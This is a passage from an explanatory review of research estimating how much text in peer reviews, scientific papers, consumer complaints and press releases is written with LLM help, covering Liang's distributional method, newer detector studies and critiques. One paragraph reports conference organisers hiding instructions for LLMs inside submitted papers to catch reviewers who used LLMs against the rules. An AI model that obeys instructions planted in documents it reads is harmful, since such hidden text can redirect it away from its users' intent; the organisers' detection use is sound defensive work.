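The estimates for the AI conferences rose sharply. Those for the journals did not rise significantly, and their 1.6% is within the margin of error of zero. EMNLP has the highest estimate. Its reviewers specialise in language processing, and Liang suggests that they may have known the new tools better than others did. Its estimate is also the least certain, because there are no earlier EMNLP reviews to show what estimate the method would give without LLMs.

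The percentages refer to sentences, so they don't mean that an LLM wrote one in ten ICLR reviews or that it formed the opinions in them. When the researchers had ChatGPT correct only the grammar and typos in human reviews, the estimate barely changed. When they had an LLM expand a reviewer's outline into full paragraphs, the method counted the result as LLM text. α therefore rises by the same amount whether a reviewer reads the paper carefully and has ChatGPT write up their notes or has it write the whole review without reading the paper.

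The estimate was higher for reviews submitted in the last three days before the deadline, for reviewers who rated their own confidence at 2 or less out of 5, and for those who replied less to authors. It was also higher for reviews without "et al.", a rough sign that they cite no other research, and for those most similar to the paper's other reviews. These are only correlations, so they don't show that LLMs make reviewers careless. A reviewer with too many papers and too little time might use ChatGPT, submit close to the deadline and reply less to authors.

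### Newer estimates for reviews

LLM use in reviews has grown a lot since then. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied ICML 2026, where some reviewers could not use LLMs at all and others could use them to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the work. Pangram rated only 52.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban, and 37.0% under the looser rules.

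That leaves 47.8% and 63.0% that Pangram did not rate as human-written. These figures are not directly comparable with Liang's, because they count whole reviews and come from a different kind of tool. They may also include many reviews that a person wrote and an LLM polished, which detectors often label as AI-written. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using an LLM, less than half of what Pangram's figure suggests. Some reviewers who used an LLM may not have admitted it or may not have answered the survey, and Pangram may have misclassified some reviews. The ban also allowed ordinary grammar checkers, some of which now use LLMs.

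The choice of rules made almost no difference to ICML's acceptance rate, which was 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the looser rules. Reviews under the looser rules were slightly longer.

Liang's finding of no significant LLM use in peer reviews at the Nature journals was probably right for 2023, but it is now out of date. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a detector on reviews from 2021 and LLM imitations, then applied it to later years. From 2024 to 2025, the share of reviews it classified as AI-generated rose from 7.3% to 20.0% at ICLR and from 1.7% to 12.3% at *Nature Communications*, one of the journals in Liang's study. The journal samples were small (the 12.3% is 50 reviews out of 406), but the detector had flagged almost nothing at either venue in 2022 and 2023.

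Even at these levels of use, a conference can't safely punish reviewers based only on a detector's result. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, which found that even a low false positive rate would lead to hundreds of wrongful accusations at a large conference. ICML's organisers instead hid instructions for LLMs in the papers, a method that doesn't depend on writing style. They identified several hundred reviews by people who had given a paper to an LLM against the rules.

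## How widely are LLMs used in writing, and what has Liang said about it?

Liang next applied his method to scientific papers, then to non-research documents such as consumer complaints and press releases. He and his colleagues estimate that by September 2024, LLMs had written or substantially changed more than a fifth of the sentences in computer science abstracts. Other researchers have since published much higher figures, partly because LLM use kept growing and partly because they count papers rather than sentences.

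### Scientific papers

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, collected 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. Most came from arXiv, the main preprint site for computer science, mathematics and physics, and the rest from bioRxiv, its counterpart in biology, and 15 Nature portfolio journals. They based their estimates on random samples of up to 2,000 of these papers a month in each field.

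The team needed examples of scientific prose written by an LLM, but an LLM given only a title will invent results. So they had it summarise a real paragraph as an outline and then write a new paragraph from that outline, which is how a busy scientist might use ChatGPT. This time they counted all words, not just adjectives, because this gave steadier estimates. In tests on papers from 2022 with known amounts of LLM text mixed in, the error stayed below 3.5 percentage points.

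| Field | Abstracts, November 2022 | Abstracts, September 2024 | Introductions, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 2.4% | 22.5% | 19.6% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | 2.9% | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Nature portfolio journals | 3.4% | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| Mathematics | 2.5% | 7.7% | 4.1% |

The first column is from just before ChatGPT's release, so it is mostly error. Subtracting it leaves a rise of about 20 points for computer science abstracts and 5 for mathematics. The growth began about five months after the release. Words such as "realm", "intricate", "showcasing" and "pivotal" were rare in computer science abstracts for more than a decade, then suddenly became common in 2023.

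Within computer science, the estimates were higher for some kinds of paper than for others.

| What the team compared | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First author's preprints in a year | 22.9% (three or more) | 20.0% (two or fewer) |
| Similarity to the closest other abstract | 23.0% (more similar) | 18.7% (less similar) |
| Length of the paper | 22.0% (up to 5,000 words) | 19.3% (longer) |

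Liang and his colleagues suggest that pressure to publish quickly may explain these patterns. But the gaps are only three or four percentage points, and even the lowest group's figure is close to a fifth, so LLM use was not confined to rushed, prolific authors. The link with paper length also disappeared among papers on language processing.

The link between LLM use and similarity has two possible explanations. Researchers in crowded fields may use LLMs to publish before their rivals, or LLMs may make abstracts sound alike. A crowded field would probably have been crowded in 2022 too, so the team compared 2023 papers with the most similar papers from 2022 and 2023. Papers with high and low LLM use were about equally similar to 2022 papers, but the high-use papers were more similar to others from 2023. This favours the second explanation, so the phrase "more crowded research areas" in the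 paper's abstract may be misleading.

On bioRxiv, the estimates were higher for authors in China and continental Europe than for those in North America and the UK, as one would expect if people use ChatGPT to help with their English. In computer science, all four regions reached similar levels.

The team read 200 computer science papers from February 2024 and found only two that disclosed LLM use. Disclosure seems to be more common in biology. Abrishami reports in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using an LLM.

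### Complaints, press releases and job postings

In *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied four kinds of English-language document: 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 537,413 corporate press releases, 15,919 press releases from United Nations country teams, and LinkedIn job postings.

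| Documents | Estimate in 2023 | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints | 15.3% (August) | 17.7% (August 2024) |
| Press releases on Newswire | 24.3% (December) | 23.8% (September 2024) |
| Press releases on PRNewswire | 16.4% (December) | 16.5% (September 2024) |
| UN press releases | 10.1% (July to September) | 13.7% (July to September 2024) |

Estimated LLM use in job postings was 3% to 4% across all 304 million postings. Among firms with no more than two postings a year, it was roughly 5% to 10%, depending on the type of job. Younger firms in this group used LLMs more, with estimates of 14.1% for those founded after 2015 and 4.0% for those founded before 1980.

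The paper's abstract gives only the figure for small firms, "nearly 10%", and dates it to late 2024, but the job data end in October 2023. The small firms' 1.4 million postings are also less than 0.5% of the total. A typical job advert on LinkedIn in 2023 probably contained little LLM text.

The team used the postcodes on the complaints to compare areas. By 2024, the estimated share of complaints written with LLM help was 18.2% in highly urban areas and 10.9% elsewhere. It was also slightly higher in areas where fewer adults had degrees (19.9% against 17.4%), although educated people usually adopt new technology first. Liang and his colleagues suggest that LLMs could help people who find it hard to write a formal complaint. But the education data are for areas rather than individuals, so the people using LLMs in less educated areas may well have degrees.

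Most of the growth happened in 2023, and the estimates then levelled off. This may mean that everyone who wanted to use an LLM was already doing so. It could also mean that newer models wrote more like people, or that users had learned to edit out the telltale words. Liang and his colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a real plateau from text that has become harder to recognise.

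### Is α a lower bound?

In the study of public documents, Liang and his colleagues suggest treating their results as a lower bound on actual use. The method can miss text that an LLM drafted and a person then heavily rewrote. Light editing also adds little to the estimate, even if someone uses ChatGPT to fix the grammar in every paper they write. When the team had an LLM proofread abstracts from five fields, α rose by only about one percentage point.

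According to the scientific-papers study, however, the method overestimates LLM use when it is low and underestimates it when it is high. "Lower bound" therefore fairly describes the figures for computer science and Newswire, but describes small ones poorly. For example, the 3% to 4% for all job postings is only slightly above the 0% to 2% that the method gave for small firms' postings before ChatGPT existed.

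### Nine in ten biomedical papers

In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) analysed about 1.2 million open-access papers from PubMed Central, a US government archive. They estimated that 89% of the papers from December 2025 showed signs of LLM writing or editing. The figure for the whole of 2025 was 77%, up from 52% in 2024 and 19% in 2023.

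Their method starts with 379 words that became unusually common in 2024. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), an earlier paper from Kobak's group, gives a good reason to attribute the change to LLMs. The words that surged in 2024 were almost all style words, whereas those that surged during the Covid pandemic were about the subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir".

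Suppose *q* is the share of papers that contain a certain word, *p*<sub>human</sub> is the share that would contain it if LLMs didn't exist, and *p*<sub>LLM</sub> is the share among papers written with an LLM's help. The share of papers written with that help, *β*, is then:

$$\beta=\frac{q-p_{\text{human}}}{p_{\text{LLM}}-p_{\text{human}}}$$

Nobody can observe *p*<sub>LLM</sub> directly, so Liang's method estimates the equivalent quantity by having an LLM write sample text. Holzwarth and colleagues instead set it to 1, the highest possible value, which gives the smallest possible *β*. For example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. That gives (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), so an LLM helped with at least 25% of abstracts.

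A single word such as "these" gives a weak bound, because many LLM-assisted abstracts don't contain it. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore count papers that contain at least one word from a long list. Nearly every LLM-assisted paper should contain one, so *p*<sub>LLM</sub> is close to 1. They treat the result as an estimate of actual use.

Holzwarth and colleagues' 89% is a share of papers, while Liang's α is a share of sentences, and the two can differ greatly. In a set of 100 papers with 200 sentences each, if ChatGPT rewrote 40 sentences in each of 60 papers, 60% of the papers would contain LLM text but only 12% of the sentences would be LLM-modified. Holzwarth and colleagues' results show the same effect. When they took a random 255-word passage from each paper instead of the full text, their estimate for December 2025 fell from 89% to 40%. For passages of that length, the estimate was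 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

The two methods also treat light editing differently. A paper can count towards the 89% if an LLM polished a few paragraphs and added one characteristic word. *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026) quotes Andrew Gray of University College London as saying that current tools can't tell fully generated text from text that an LLM only corrected. Liang's proofreading test suggests that his method can tell them apart to some extent, at least for a whole collection.

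Liang's data stop in September 2024, cover different journals and measure something else, so it would be wrong to conclude that his figures were several times too low. It would also be wrong to conclude that nine in ten biomedical papers are AI-written.

### Does the criticism of Liang's method hold up?

Holzwarth and colleagues also write that no earlier method gives reliable estimates. They object that Liang's approach depends on which LLM researchers use for the sample text and what they ask it to write. As evidence, they cite two studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 that both used sample text. Liang estimated 18%, and Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta estimated 35%.

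This objection is serious, but the comparison counts against Liang's estimate less than it appears to. His 18% is a share of sentences, and Holzwarth and colleagues list it alongside shares of papers without noting the difference. Liang also reports in his dissertation that the peer-review estimates stayed accurate when his team used a different prompt. Still, real authors use far more prompts and models than any test can cover, and LLMs' vocabulary changes with each new version. The upward trend in Liang's figures is therefore more reliable than their exact level.

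The newer method also has a weakness, because its results depend heavily on a guess about what people would have written without LLMs. To compare countries, Holzwarth and colleagues used one fixed list of words. In 2022, 83% of papers contained at least one of them, and by 2025, 95% did. Extending the earlier trend gives an estimate of 68% LLM use. But if changes in people's own writing meant that 88% of papers would have contained a listed word without LLMs, the same formula would give 58%. A simulation recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but it assumed that the human word frequencies were known, so it didn't test this guess.

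Holzwarth and colleagues accept that people may be picking up LLM vocabulary, or deliberately avoiding it, and that this affects both Liang's method and their own. They expect such changes to be smaller and slower than those caused by direct LLM editing. Surveys support them. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70% of respondents said they used LLMs for help with writing.

The same uncertainty applies in other fields. *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026) discusses a preprint that estimates that more than half of recent astronomy papers had LLM help. The preprint warns that nobody has been able to observe LLM-free word frequencies since November 2022, so "every estimate in this literature rests on the model chosen for it".

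Holzwarth and colleagues add country figures to Liang's finding about regions. They estimate that LLMs were used in 72% of 2025 papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers, and in 37% from countries where most people are. South Korea had the highest estimate (85%) and the UK the lowest (28%). If many of these authors are using LLMs to translate or correct their English, a high estimate is little evidence of the quality of the research.

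### LLMs as a source of feedback

Liang has also studied whether LLMs can help authors improve their papers. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (2023), Liang, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the text of 3,096 papers from Nature journals and 1,709 from ICLR, and asked it for comments like those in a peer review. They then used software to match its comments with those of the human reviewers.

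| Average overlap in comments | Nature journals | ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one human reviewer | 30.85% | 39.23% |
| Two human reviewers | 28.58% | 35.25% |

GPT-4 made comments specific to each paper. When the team swapped its comments between papers in the same journal and category, their overlap with human reviewers' comments fell from 30.85% to 0.43%. GPT-4 was also more likely to make a point that several reviewers had made. At the Nature journals, it raised 11.39% of the points made by one reviewer and 31.67% of those made by three or more.

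Two human reviewers share only about a third of their comments, though, so matching their level of overlap is a low standard. Overlap also doesn't measure whether a comment is correct or important. GPT-4 was about 11 times less likely than people to comment on a paper's novelty. It often failed to criticise the design of a method in depth, and tended to suggest testing on more datasets instead. These results describe a model from 2023, and current ones are far more capable.

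The team also surveyed 308 researchers in AI and computational biology who had received GPT-4's comments on their papers. Of these, 57.4% found the comments helpful or very helpful, and 82.4% found them more useful than comments from at least some human reviewers. The participants volunteered, so they may have been more enthusiastic than most researchers.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) later tested what authors do with such feedback. They randomly divided 31,020 arXiv preprints from early 2024 into two groups. They emailed authors in one group a link to LLM comments on their paper, along with suggested titles and a grammar check, and did not contact authors in the other group.

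Over the next month, papers in the first group had 12.55% more revisions. Authors rarely revise a preprint in any given month, so this was an increase of only 0.005 revisions per paper, or one for every 200 papers. Some authors never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the comments may have been larger. But the email alone might have prompted some authors to update an old preprint, and the experiment had no group that received an email without feedback.

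The increase was statistically significant among authors outside English-speaking countries (19.9%), those early in their careers (18.9%) and those with fewer influential papers (20.2%). It was close to zero for authors in English-speaking countries. Wang and colleagues conclude that LLM feedback may help most where good criticism is hard to get. This is plausible, but a significant result in one group and not in another doesn't prove the groups differ.

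The experiment also used α in a new way. Wang and colleagues calculated it for the abstracts each author posted over the following year, then averaged the results by author. Among people who had shown little sign of LLM use before, the average was 0.150 for those who received feedback and 0.142 for the others. Liang designed the method for large collections, and a score based on one person's few abstracts is unreliable. The comparison is still reasonable because random assignment should spread the errors evenly between the groups. Using these scores to judge individual authors would bring back the problem that led Liang to develop the method.

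### What Liang has said

Liang's public remarks are mostly about why people use LLMs rather than whether they should. In *Researchers warned against using AI to peer review academic papers* (Quach, 2024), he says of the rise in LLM use just before review deadlines that "one of the underlying causes" is probably the fast pace of research and "people feeling under pressure". His data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. He is more sympathetic than the conference organisers and publishers in the same article, who warned reviewers against handing the job to ChatGPT.

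He also told Quach that he had asked ChatGPT to critique one of his team's papers, and that it made some of the same points as the human reviewers. In the GPT-4 study, he and his co-authors still write that expert human review should remain the foundation of science. They see LLM feedback as most useful before submission, or when an author can't get timely advice from an expert.

In his dissertation, Liang makes a similar case for early-career researchers and those at institutions with few resources, who often struggle to get comments on a draft. He is more critical of AI-text detectors, arguing that institutions that adopt them disadvantage people who write in less dominant varieties of a language. He treats this as a question of fairness in how society governs AI.
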